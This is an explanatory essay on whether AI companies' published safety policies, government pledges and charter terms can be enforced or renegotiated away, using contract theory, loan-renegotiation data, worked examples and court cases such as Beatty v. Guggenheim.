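# Renegotiation and legal standing as limits on AI companies' safety promises

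## What AI companies promise about safety and who receives the promise

An AI safety commitment is a statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something, made so that others can rely on it. The company may promise to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, to guard the model against theft, or to hold back a release until its safeguards are ready. Most of these commitments date from 2023 or later. Many appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers describe how they test their models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Eight of the frameworks contain conditions under which the developer would halt work on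 a model, and all twelve contain provisions for updating the framework.

A company's power to update its safety promises creates a problem for the people a dangerous model would harm, most of whom work outside the company. They want to know whether a promise will still hold when keeping it is expensive. Careful wording helps them a little, but it matters more who received the promise, who may change it, and who can go to court over it.

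### The parts of a legal promise

A promisor is the person who makes a promise, and a promisee is the person who receives it. If a woman pays a painter to repaint her father's house, the painter is the promisor and she is the promisee. Her father is an intended beneficiary, meaning someone outside the contract whom its parties meant to benefit and who can therefore enforce it. A neighbour whose own house would sell for more after the repainting is only an incidental beneficiary, meaning he would gain from the work but cannot sue if the painter fails to do it.

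Lawyers would say that the neighbour lacks standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. A person with standing still needs a remedy, which is whatever the court can order if the claim succeeds. This is usually money, but sometimes the court orders the company to do what it promised or to stop doing what it agreed not to do. The difference is large for AI safety, because compensation after a catastrophe is a poor substitute for an order that stops a release. Compensation is also hard to calculate when a company skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong.

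Whoever holds a right can waive it, which means deciding not to enforce it. If the daughter tells the painter to forget the job, her father may have nothing left to enforce.

Courts generally treat a promise as a contract only when the recipient gave something in return, with some exceptions for people who reasonably relied on the promise and were harmed as a result. A company that posts a safety policy on its website has usually received nothing from the people who read it.

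### Boards, stockholders and charters

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their internal affairs. A board of directors oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. The stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters. The charter, the founding document that the company files with the state, sets out the classes of stock and the powers of each.

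A board can ordinarily change a company policy by itself, but it normally also needs a stockholder vote to amend the charter. Each commitment has an amendment rule, which states whose consent is required to change it. Insiders are the directors, founders and investors whose consent is enough to change a company's commitment.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's for-profit arm took the same form in its 2025 restructuring. This form gives directors legal protection when they put safety ahead of profit, but the public cannot sue to make them do so, because Delaware law allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue over how directors strike the balance.

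### Five kinds of commitment

The plainest kind of promise is a published policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in one situation, when it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether those conditions hold. It promises less elsewhere in the policy, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's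 Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes added checks. For example, the version of April 29, 2026 gave the Trust power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

A pledge to a government has a more definite audience. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intend to keep to the terms until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text has no penalty clause and gives no person or body the legal power to make a company keep its commitments. When the pledges were announced, the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some called for outside oversight without detailing who would hold the companies accountable.

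The administration that received those promises left office in January 2025. Its successor obtained its own pledge on September 29, 2026, when six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord morally binding (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

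A promise in a company's charter is built more deeply into its structure. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how Anthropic amended its charter to create a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust may hold. The stock gives the Trust the power to elect directors, and the Trust's arrangements aim to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. This promise concerns who will make decisions, without specifying what they will decide.

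Contracts with partners are harder to observe because companies rarely publish them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a near example, the memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The memoranda allowed the institute direct access to the companies' models to assess their risks. They may not be contracts, since many memoranda of understanding record an intention to cooperate without creating any obligation. A court would look at the wording to decide.

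The last kind is a duty set by statute. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, though the company supplies most of the framework's content.

| Kind of commitment | Who makes it | Who receives it | Who can change it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company | The public at large, with no particular promisee | The company's board | Ordinarily no one in contract, though other law may reach false statements |
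| Pledge to a government | The company | The government of the day | The company, by revising or withdrawing its pledge | No one, where the pledge creates no legal duty |
| Charter term | The corporation, through its board and stockholders | The stockholders, including holders of any special class | The board and stockholders, by whatever votes the charter and state law require | Mainly stockholders |
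| Contract with a partner | The company | The partner | The company and the partner together | Either party, and an intended beneficiary if there is one |
| Duty set by statute | The legislature sets the duty and the company writes the details | The public, through the state | The legislature for the duty, and the company for the details within legal limits | Whoever the statute authorises, often a state attorney general |

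A company that has only published a policy or signed a pledge can revise its promise alone, and ordinarily no one has a contract claim against it. If the promise is in a charter or a contract, the company also needs the consent of its investors or a business partner to change it. But either may profit from the release that the promise was meant to delay.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

A company can promise to pause in good faith and later prefer not to. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the person who prefers it today will predictably want to abandon it later. Suppose a promise to pause is worth 10 to a company, in trust, recruits and goodwill from regulators, and there is a one-in-five chance that circumstances will someday call for a pause that would lose the company 30. The expected loss is 6, so the promise is worth making, and the company can make it sincerely.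 If those circumstances arise, the company has already received the 10 and has yet to lose the 30. It now prefers not to pause, unless breaking its word would lose it more than 30 through legal penalties or damage to its reputation. Outsiders who understood the arithmetic would have discounted the promise from the start. Companies can also change their minds for better reasons than avoiding a loss, and it can be open to dispute which kind of reason applied. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause that it had made in 2023, and its reasons are disputable in this way.

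### Whether companies kept their White House commitments

The 2023 pledges are a natural place to look for evidence because many companies made the same promises and no one could enforce them. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text, and gave each of the sixteen signatories one point or none on each indicator. A company earned the point only if documents it had released by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 363 (75.6%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

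The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in the second averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the pledges fitted the earlier signatories' existing business better.

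The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The companies had promised to limit access to unreleased weights, keep them in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic gave any public sign of an insider-threat programme. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.

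A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting, and a firm has good reasons not to disclose how it protects its most valuable files. Some low scorers hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

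Other features of the method also raise scores. Half the companies made no audio or image models, yet they received full marks for the commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images, which is worth four of the 30 points. Some indicators, such as "protect children", were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other actions worked against the goal. The totals are therefore only a rough measure of what companies disclose, and they are less reliable as a measure of what companies do.

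They are even weaker evidence on whether the pledges changed anything, because the study has no comparison with what the companies would have done anyway. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know what it can do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies keep the promises that help their business, though secrecy and vague drafting could produce something similar. The study does establish that the design was flawed, because the White House collected promises without setting up a mechanism for checking on them.

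AI companies sometimes hold back without being required to. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Such a pause may do a great deal of good while it lasts, but if a company can end it by its own decision, outsiders have little to rely on should the company's interests change.

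If enforcing a safety promise requires both legal standing and a motive, the promise binds a company only when someone who can enforce it would also benefit from doing so. A member of the public might benefit from a delayed release but have no standing to demand it, while a large investor might have standing but prefer the release.

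## Renegotiation-proof agreements in contract theory

Someone who can enforce a promise can usually also agree to give it up, and may do so in exchange for something. Economists use the term renegotiation when the parties to an agreement consent to replace its terms after circumstances have changed. Courts do not typically interfere when both sides agree to rescind a contract and write another, as Dewatripont and Maskin observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (1990). Courts also generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid amendment. An outsider who relies on a contract therefore needs to know whether the parties will later prefer to rewrite it.

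### What the term means

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if no situation can arise in which all its parties would prefer to replace it. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, similarly require that at no stage will the parties find it mutually beneficial to scrap the contract and reach another agreement. In symbols, let uᵢ(c, s) be what party i gets under contract c once situation s has arisen. Then c is renegotiation-proof if there is no situation s, and no alternative contract c′ open to the parties, for which uᵢ(c′, s) > uᵢ(c, s) for every party i.

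The formula does not include losses to outsiders, however large. If the parties would each gain a little from changing the agreement, it is not renegotiation-proof, even if the change would ruin their neighbours.

Dewatripont and Maskin explain that the parties to a contract may all later want to replace it, because their aims can shift when they learn something new or when one of them does something irreversible. They illustrate irreversibility with a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would rather cancel the test. Pupils who expect the cancellation may not study at all. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that if a contract already provides for every contingency, the freedom to rewrite it can only hurt the parties, because they could have included any useful change at the start.

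Game theorists also use the term where there is no contract. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) studied players who meet repeatedly and deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. They start from an equilibrium, a plan of play that no single player ever wants to depart from. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would do better by switching to what the same plan prescribes at some other point. Bernheim and Ray published the same definition that year, according to Ray's 2006 lecture notes, also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*.

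Ray gives a small example with two players and two rounds. In the first round, each player earns 4 if both cooperate, but a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 5. In the second, they can settle on an outcome worth 3 to each or one worth 1 to each. They agree to take the 3s if both cooperated and the 1s if anyone cheated. Cheating gains a player 1 now and loses 2 later, so this threat would deter it if the players were sure to carry it out. But once someone has cheated, both players prefer the 3s, so they will probably forgive, and a player who expects forgiveness will cheat.

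The contractual definition applies to terms that a court would enforce unless the parties changed them. In repeated games, the players must choose to carry out punishments themselves, so the repeated-game definition is better suited to analyzing reputation.

### A contract meant to scare off a rival

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, examined an attempt to use a contract against someone outside it. A firm that already serves a market, the incumbent, fears that a rival will enter. It would like the rival to expect a fight, in which the incumbent produces so much that prices fall and the newcomer loses money. The trouble is that once the rival has arrived, the incumbent would earn more by cutting output and sharing the market. So it signs a contract with its workers, and events run in this order:

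1. The incumbent promises its workers high severance pay, which makes layoffs expensive.
2. The rival sees the contract and decides whether to enter, a step it cannot undo.
3. If the rival has entered, the incumbent and its workers may replace the contract.
4. The incumbent chooses how many people to employ and how much to produce.

Suppose that after a rival enters, the incumbent earns 2 if it keeps its whole workforce and 6 before severance pay if it cuts back. If severance pay is 8, cutting back leaves it with a loss of 2, so it keeps everyone on and output stays high. A rival who expects this stays out.

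If the rival enters anyway, the contract has failed to deter it and now only burdens the incumbent and its workers. Assume the workers could earn as much elsewhere. They will never collect the severance pay of 8, because the incumbent will not lay anyone off at that price. If they agree to lower it to 3, the incumbent cuts back and keeps 3 instead of 2, while the workers collect 3 instead of nothing. Any figure between 0 and 4 leaves both sides better off. The rival can work this out in advance, so it enters. Dewatripont concludes that the contract does not deter entry when the firm and its workers have the same information.

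Private information can restore some of the deterrence. Suppose instead that the extra profit from cutting back is either 2 or 7, with equal odds, and that only the incumbent knows which. The workers propose the new severance pay. If they ask for just under 2, the incumbent always accepts. If they ask for just under 7, it accepts only half the time, but they collect about 3.5 on average, so they ask for just under 7. Half the time, the incumbent refuses and keeps producing at the high level. It cannot persuade the workers to take less by saying its extra profit is small, because they cannot check. The rival now faces an even chance that the incumbent will keep output high if it enters, which may be enough to keep it out.

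Dewatripont's model is more complex than this, but it relies on the same difficulty. The parties cannot agree to cut output when the better-informed side has a reason to misstate its position. Dewatripont found that private information can help the parties to a contract commit themselves against an outsider, although economists usually regard it as a problem for them because it makes risk harder to share.

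However, Beaudry and Poitevin (1994) found in *The Commitment Value of Contracts under Dynamic Renegotiation* that a contract loses all its strategic value if the parties can renegotiate during production as well as before it begins. The example above suggests why. When the incumbent refuses to pay nearly 7, the workers learn that its extra profit is only 2, and they would do well to come back with a lower demand. An incumbent that expects a lower demand later may refuse the high one even if it could afford it.

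Physical commitments are harder to undo than contracts. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) notes that a firm cannot negotiate away a capital investment such as a factory, whereas the parties to a contract can cancel it as soon as that suits them all. By the same logic, if a developer lacks the chips to train a larger model, outsiders need not rely on its promise not to train one.

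### A pledge to pause that investors would sell

An AI company's safety pledge can have the same structure as the severance contract. Suppose a developer promises its investors that if a model fails a safety test, it will pause or else pay them 50. Releasing the model would earn the developer 30 and cause the public an expected harm of 100 (the harm multiplied by its probability). The model then fails the test.

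| What the developer does | Developer | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases and pays the 50 | −20 | 50 | −100 |
| Buys a waiver at price p and releases | 30 − p | p | −100 |

If it expected to pay the penalty, the developer would pause rather than lose 20. But the investors get nothing from a pause, so both sides are better off than under a pause if the developer pays the investors any amount between 0 and 30 to waive the penalty. At a price of 10, for example, the developer keeps 20 and the investors gain 10.

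A larger penalty does not help. A penalty of 500 would make the developer even less willing to break the pledge outright, but the investors would still collect nothing from a pause, so they would still sell the waiver for any sum up to 30.

The deal creates 30 for the developer and the investors to share and costs everyone else 100. If the public could organise and join the negotiation, it would pay more than 30 to prevent the release. The public is not a party to the negotiation, so the release goes ahead. Outsiders who foresee this never believe the pledge, so it earns the developer no trust.

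### When a pledge survives

Whether the pause survives renegotiation depends on who holds the right to enforce it. Suppose the release is worth 30 to the developer, and the right belongs to a business partner who would lose 5 from it. The partner would sell the right for any price above 5, and the developer would pay any price below 30, so they can agree to lift the pause. If the right instead belongs to someone who would lose 100, such as an insurer that must cover the harm, that holder would demand at least 100. The developer cannot profitably pay more than 30, so the pause holds.

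With full information and free bargaining, then, a pledge survives only if the people who must consent to a change would together lose more than the company gains from it. If G is the company's gain and L₁, L₂, … Lₙ are the losses of the n people who must consent, the condition is

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > G.

If the losses add up to less than G, the company can pay each person more than they lose and still gain. If they add up to more, no set of payments can satisfy everyone. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it falls on people who have a say in the matter.

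Investors who own shares in the developer may even gain from waiving the pledge, because they profit when it releases a successful model. They might therefore waive the pledge without asking for compensation.

The condition must also hold in every situation that could arise. If the holder of a right would lose 100 by giving it up, the right is safe while a release is worth 30 to the developer, but not if a later model is worth 150. The amendment rule also affects how much the developer must pay. If three people would lose 5, 5 and 100, the developer must pay at least 110 when all three have to agree, but only a little over 10 when two votes are enough.

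The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a company can break a promise without asking anyone to waive it. If the release were worth 60, the company could ignore the holder who stands to lose 100, pay the penalty of 50 and keep 10. The promise is safe only if the penalty also exceeds the gain, or if a court will order the company to stop.

### How often lenders and borrowers rewrite their agreements

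Corporate loans can be used to study how common renegotiation is in practice, because public companies must disclose material loans and any changes to them. Lenders often restrict what a borrower may do with its business. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, studied 1,000 credit agreements that financial institutions made with 799 listed American firms between 1996 and 2005. The loans averaged $450 million over 3.3 years. Roberts and Sufi then searched each borrower's later filings for the first change to the amount, interest rate or maturity date.

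Borrowers and lenders had renegotiated 75% of the loans before they fell due. The share was over 90% for loans longer than a year and 96% for those longer than three years. The average change was $193 million in the amount and 2.1 years in the maturity. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations had any direct or indirect connection with a missed payment or a breach of the loan's conditions. More often, the borrower's prospects had changed or the borrower had found better terms elsewhere.

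The 75% excludes 147 loans whose outcome Roberts and Sufi could not observe, mostly because the borrower stopped filing reports. If none of those had changed, the figure would be 64.5%. But they also did not count amendments that relaxed only the restrictions on the borrower's conduct, the terms most like a safety promise, and they recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan. Roberts (2011), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, followed loans through successive changes. According to the abstract, the typical bank loan was renegotiated five times, or once every nine months.

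Roberts also argues that borrowers accept such restrictive terms because they expect to be able to renegotiate them. If AI companies reason the same way, outsiders can infer little from the strictness of a safety promise about how the company will behave when keeping it becomes expensive.

The comparison with AI is limited, though, because a bank that relaxes a loan's conditions gives up protection for its own money, whereas the investors in the worked example give up protection for other people. The bank therefore has more reason to judge the change carefully and ask for something in return. If lenders rewrite terms this often with their own money at stake, investors would presumably be at least as willing.

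### Information that one side lacks

Dewatripont's argument relied on a firm knowing more about its profits than its workers did. In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) found that a contract can also survive renegotiation because one party to it cannot see what an outsider has done. In one of their examples, a negotiator would like to be able to refuse a stingy offer. She gets 3 from accepting a generous offer, 1 from accepting a stingy one, and 0 from refusing. Without a contract, she would accept a stingy offer, so her opponent makes one.

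She therefore signs a contract with a neutral third party. She owes him a fee if she accepts an offer, and 1 less if she refuses. Refusing a stingy offer now leaves her no worse off than accepting it, so an opponent who expects her to refuse makes the generous offer instead. If a stingy offer did come, she and the third party could both gain by rewriting the contract so that she accepted it and they shared the extra 1. But the third party sees only whether she accepts the offer, not what it was. He suspects that it was generous and that she wants to avoid part of the fee, so he refuses to renegotiate and the contract stays in force.

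This does not work in every setting. Gerratana and Koçkesen give a second game in which the third party is equally ignorant and the contract achieves nothing. Even in the bargaining example, the contract would fail if the third party could verify the offer. A related paper, *Commitment without Reputation*, considers parties with private information and contracts that outsiders cannot observe. A very wide range of outcomes is possible under those conditions, so the theory gives little guidance about which will occur.

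In the worked AI example, the investors' ignorance of the test result would not protect the pledge. They lose nothing from a release, so they don't need to know the result before accepting money for a waiver. They would hesitate only if refusing might pay them more. Suppose the release is worth either 30 or 80 and only the developer knows which. If it is worth 80, the developer will release even without a waiver, pay the 50 and keep 30. Investors who think there is a 70% chance of this expect 35 from refusing. A developer whose release is worth 30 cannot offer that much for a waiver, so it pauses. A developer whose release is worth 80 still goes ahead, so private information protects the pledge only when the developer has less to gain from breaking it.

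Relying on secrecy for safety is also awkward. Dewatripont and Maskin show that parties may deliberately avoid setting up monitoring systems, because they cannot use information they cannot observe to renegotiate. Most people who worry about dangerous models instead want outside reviewers to have access to test results and investors to be well informed about the risks. This openness has strong advantages, but it removes uncertainty that might have prevented a waiver.

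### Delay, expense and limits on payment

Renegotiation takes time and money, which can protect an agreement. If rewriting it costs k in total, the survival condition becomes L₁ + … + Lₙ + k > G. In corporate lending, k is modest. Roberts and Sufi report that lenders charge a fee for most amendments, but direct costs such as legal fees tend to be relatively small. For an AI company that has only published a policy, k may be little more than the cost of drafting a new version and holding a board meeting.

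Making delay more harmful to the parties could help a contract withstand renegotiation. Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied a buyer and a seller who agree on a sale before either knows what the goods will be worth to them. If the parties can instantly renegotiate any wasteful outcome, only fixed-price contracts are renegotiation-proof. If renegotiation takes time and waiting hurts the parties, many more contracts are renegotiation-proof, because the parties would lose more by waiting for a new deal than they could gain from it.

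In the AI example, suppose each day of delay costs the developer 1 because competitors are catching up. A 30-day procedure would then use up the whole gain from a waiver. Delay could realistically be this costly in a fast-moving industry, so a mandatory notice period may be more effective than a large penalty. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's model, however, the delay is part of the bargaining process and the parties cannot change it. The developer and its investors can agree to shorten a notice period that exists only in their contract, so the requirement would have to come from a source they do not control, such as a statute.

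Another obstacle arises when the parties cannot freely transfer benefits to each other. *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints* (Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, 1993) analyses this case. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary, contracts with third parties can then have a commitment effect in some games even though the parties can renegotiate.

In the worked example, the partner who would lose 5 from a waiver sells the right when the developer can pay for it. If the developer can offer nothing, the partner refuses, because a waiver would bring only the loss. Without payments, anyone who must consent and would lose anything at all has a reason to refuse, even if the losses do not exceed 30.

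This suggests that an AI company's promises should be enforced by people who may not accept money from it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's arrangements, which aim to keep Anthropic's trustees free of any financial interest in the company, are somewhat similar. Such a rule has to cover favours as well as cash, since a developer could offer a job, a donation or early access to a model. Even then, an enforcer who loses nothing from a release has no reason to refuse an unpaid waiver.

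### Many claimants

It is harder to reach a deal with many people than with one. *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1996) applied this to companies that might default on their debts. If a company can easily persuade its creditors to accept less, its managers may be tempted to default when they could have paid. Borrowing from several creditors discourages such defaults by making a new deal harder or more expensive to reach. But it also makes the debt hard to adjust when a default is beyond the managers' control.

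The evidence on loans is less encouraging. Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders was largely unrelated to whether a loan was renegotiated, though the average loan had 8.6 lenders and major changes often needed all of them to agree. A few banks with similar interests and experienced lawyers seem able to renegotiate. Thousands of bondholders, whom the study did not cover, might not be. But a group of large investors in an AI company looks more like the banks.

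Spreading a right among many people can even weaken it. Suppose 1,000 residents would each lose 0.1 from a release, a total of 100, and that a majority of them can waive the pledge. Each resident knows that one vote is unlikely to decide the matter, so each has reason to sell it for as little as 0.01. The developer may then be able to buy the 501 votes it needs for about 5. If all 1,000 had to agree, any resident could block the waiver, so the developer would have to pay each of them at least 0.1, or 100 in total.

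*Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims* (Boukouras, 2014) proposes distributing many financial claims to strangers, each of which entitles its holder to compensation if the parties rewrite their contract. Economists had already suggested that parties could promise to pay a third party if they ever renegotiated, but the third party might strike a deal with them.

The scheme fails if the parties know how many claims exist, because they can offer to buy every claim for a trivial sum. Each holder reasons that if even one claim stays outstanding, the parties will not renegotiate and the claims will pay nothing, so any price is better than keeping one. If nobody knows the number of claims, the developer can never be sure of having bought them all. In the worked example, if each claim paid 50, a single missing claim would cost the developer more than the 30 it hopes to gain, so it would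 not try.

Boukouras suggests that the parties could print a large stack of claims, destroy a random handful without counting them, and hand out the rest in a marketplace. He describes the contribution as "rather theoretical", and an AI company's investors seem unlikely to agree to it. It is useful because it shows that not knowing who else has a claim can block a waiver, even when everyone knows exactly what a release is worth.

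### Reputation

A developer that buys a waiver may still lose customers, staff or political goodwill. In the worked example, the developer will pause if that loss is greater than 30, even though its investors would let it proceed. Reputation is also the only one of these supports that could apply to a policy nobody has the right to enforce.

Farrell and Maskin identified a weakness in punishments that hurt the people who impose them, which is that those people have a reason to forgive. Suppose two players each earn 2 per round by cooperating and 1 per round if both defect. Defecting forever after a betrayal would hurt the victim as much as the cheat, so both would rather resume cooperating. A better punishment makes the victim no worse off. If the cheat must cooperate for several rounds while the victim defects, the victim earns 3 per round instead of 2 and has no reason to stop early. Farrell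 and Maskin prove that cooperation can survive renegotiation if the players are patient enough and each faces a punishment of this kind.

Few of the people who might punish an AI company have as little to lose by doing so as the victim. A business that stops using the best available model harms itself, and may return once the company has published a new policy and an explanation. But an engineer with an equally good offer from a competitor loses little by leaving, and a regulator who already wanted stricter rules may even welcome a reason to impose them. Reputation should therefore restrain a company most when the people it disappoints have good alternatives, and much less when its competitors have made no better promises.

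Pearce and Stacchetti's *Relational Contracts* notes that people often combine informal understandings with legal contracts that they expect to rewrite as they go along. Outsiders may then find it hard to tell whether a particular change is a betrayal or just part of how the parties work together. Revisions to safety policies can be equally hard to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 pledge to pause. Concern for its reputation did not prevent the change, though it may have influenced what the company promised instead. Outsiders could at least see that change because the policy was public, but they might never hear of a waiver that investors granted in private.

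### Mechanisms designed to block renegotiation

Some recent theory gives more reason to think that a contract's own terms can prevent renegotiation. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) starts with an employer who cannot observe how hard an employee works. The employer motivates her by tying her pay to results, which exposes her to bad luck. Once she has done the work, that risk no longer serves a purpose, so the employer can make both of them better off by offering her a fixed wage slightly below her average pay. But if she expects a fixed wage from the start, she has no reason to work hard.

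Their solution is to build a private lottery into the original contract. If the employer proposes new terms, the employee can report this through a confidential channel. A coin toss then makes her position under the original contract either better or worse, and only she learns the result. If her position improves, she rejects the proposal and keeps the improved original terms at the employer's expense. If it worsens, she accepts. The employer cannot tell which case he is in and loses on average by proposing new terms, so he never does. The employee works hard because she knows her pay will depend on results.

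An earlier version, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), described the device as a kind of mediator that passes private messages. Someone could bribe or pressure a mediator, so both versions use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. Cryptography keeps the messages secret while the parties are bargaining and makes them verifiable when the contract takes effect. The 2026 paper includes working demonstration code and extends the approach to other kinds of renegotiation, including new offers that supplement the original contract without replacing it.

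A developer that wanted outsiders to believe its pledge might try a similar arrangement with its investors, so that it would lose more by proposing a waiver than it would gain from the release. However, the contract in the main model depends on output that everyone can see, whereas a safety pledge depends on whether an AI model has failed a test, which a program on a blockchain cannot determine on its own. Someone has to run the test and report the result. If the developer does this, it can avoid asking for a waiver by reporting that a failed model passed.

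## The legal power to amend one's own promises

The parties to an agreement might try to prevent renegotiation by promising each other never to change the terms, but they can usually agree to cancel that promise too. A company has much the same freedom to cancel a promise it writes into its own charter.

### Clauses that forbid later changes

The best-known statement of the rule comes from a dispute over mining claims in the Yukon. The Guggenheim Exploration Company sent an employee, Beatty, to investigate claims that it had an option to buy. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business, and required any waiver or change of its terms to be signed and in writing. Beatty and a partner then bought rights in some neighbouring claims. The company's president and general manager agreed to this, but nobody put the consent in writing. When the company later bought those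 claims, it argued that its spoken consent did not count and that Beatty could not keep his profit.

In *Beatty v. Guggenheim* (1919), Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other". By his reasoning, a contract is binding because the parties agreed to it, so a later agreement between the same parties is equally binding and prevails where the two conflict.

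The same reasoning can defeat a clause that requires other people's consent. In another New York case, *Peabody v. Interborough Rapid Transit*, a lease required the consent of every stockholder before its terms could change. The corporation had 600,000 shares outstanding, and the court thought unanimous consent was practically impossible to obtain. It reasoned that parties who set formalities for changing a contract can also waive them. An AI company and its business partner might likewise be able to waive a promise never to weaken a safety term without the consent of, say, a panel of scientists, unless the law already protected the panel as an intended beneficiary.

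Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce a complete ban on changes to a two-party contract. The courts derived their general rule from disputes about clauses like Beatty's, which required only that changes be in writing. Davis also doubted that parties could escape the rule by sending disputes to an arbitrator with instructions to ignore it, because they could later agree to remove the arbitrator's authority.

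Legislatures have since given some force to contract clauses that require changes to be in writing. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted, does so for sales of goods. New York passed a broader statute, although one judge in *Green v. Doniger* worried that people would evade it by calling a change an abandonment of the contract.

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), upholding a clause that required both sides to sign any variation of their contract. Rock occupied serviced offices in London under the contract, and by February 2012 it owed MWB more than £12,000. Its director proposed to spread the payments over later months, and the trial judge found that an MWB credit controller had accepted by telephone. Her boss rejected the plan, and MWB locked Rock out. The Court of Appeal followed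 Cardozo's reasoning and held that the telephone agreement had also dispensed with the clause, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

Lord Sumption, writing for four of the five judges, argued that every contract limits what its parties may do later, so they could also limit how they make changes. Taken broadly, his argument might support a ban on all changes, but the case was only about the form a change must take. Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result for narrower reasons, observed that no one doubts that the parties can together remove a clause restricting the form of changes if they do so in a signed document. He thought it conceptually impossible for them to give up that freedom.

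Such a clause would still be somewhat useful in a safety agreement. It would stop a junior manager from waiving a test over the phone, and it would leave a document for a court or regulator to find. But two companies could still drop the test if both boards wanted to.

### Whether parties should be able to bind themselves

Some scholars think the law should enforce a ban on changing a contract if both parties want the ban. Jolls (1997) argued in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* that parties can be better off if they commit to keeping their original contract, even if both later want to modify it.

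Davis illustrates the argument with a retailer who hires a developer in March to build a website for an October launch. The developer quotes £100,000, knowing the work will cost him £130,000. In August, when it is too late to hire anyone else, he threatens to stop unless the retailer pays £140,000. If she believes him, she will probably pay. Other developers can use the same trick, so customers find it hard to tell which developers are really cheap. A developer who could not renegotiate would have no reason to quote a price below his costs or to bluff about quitting.

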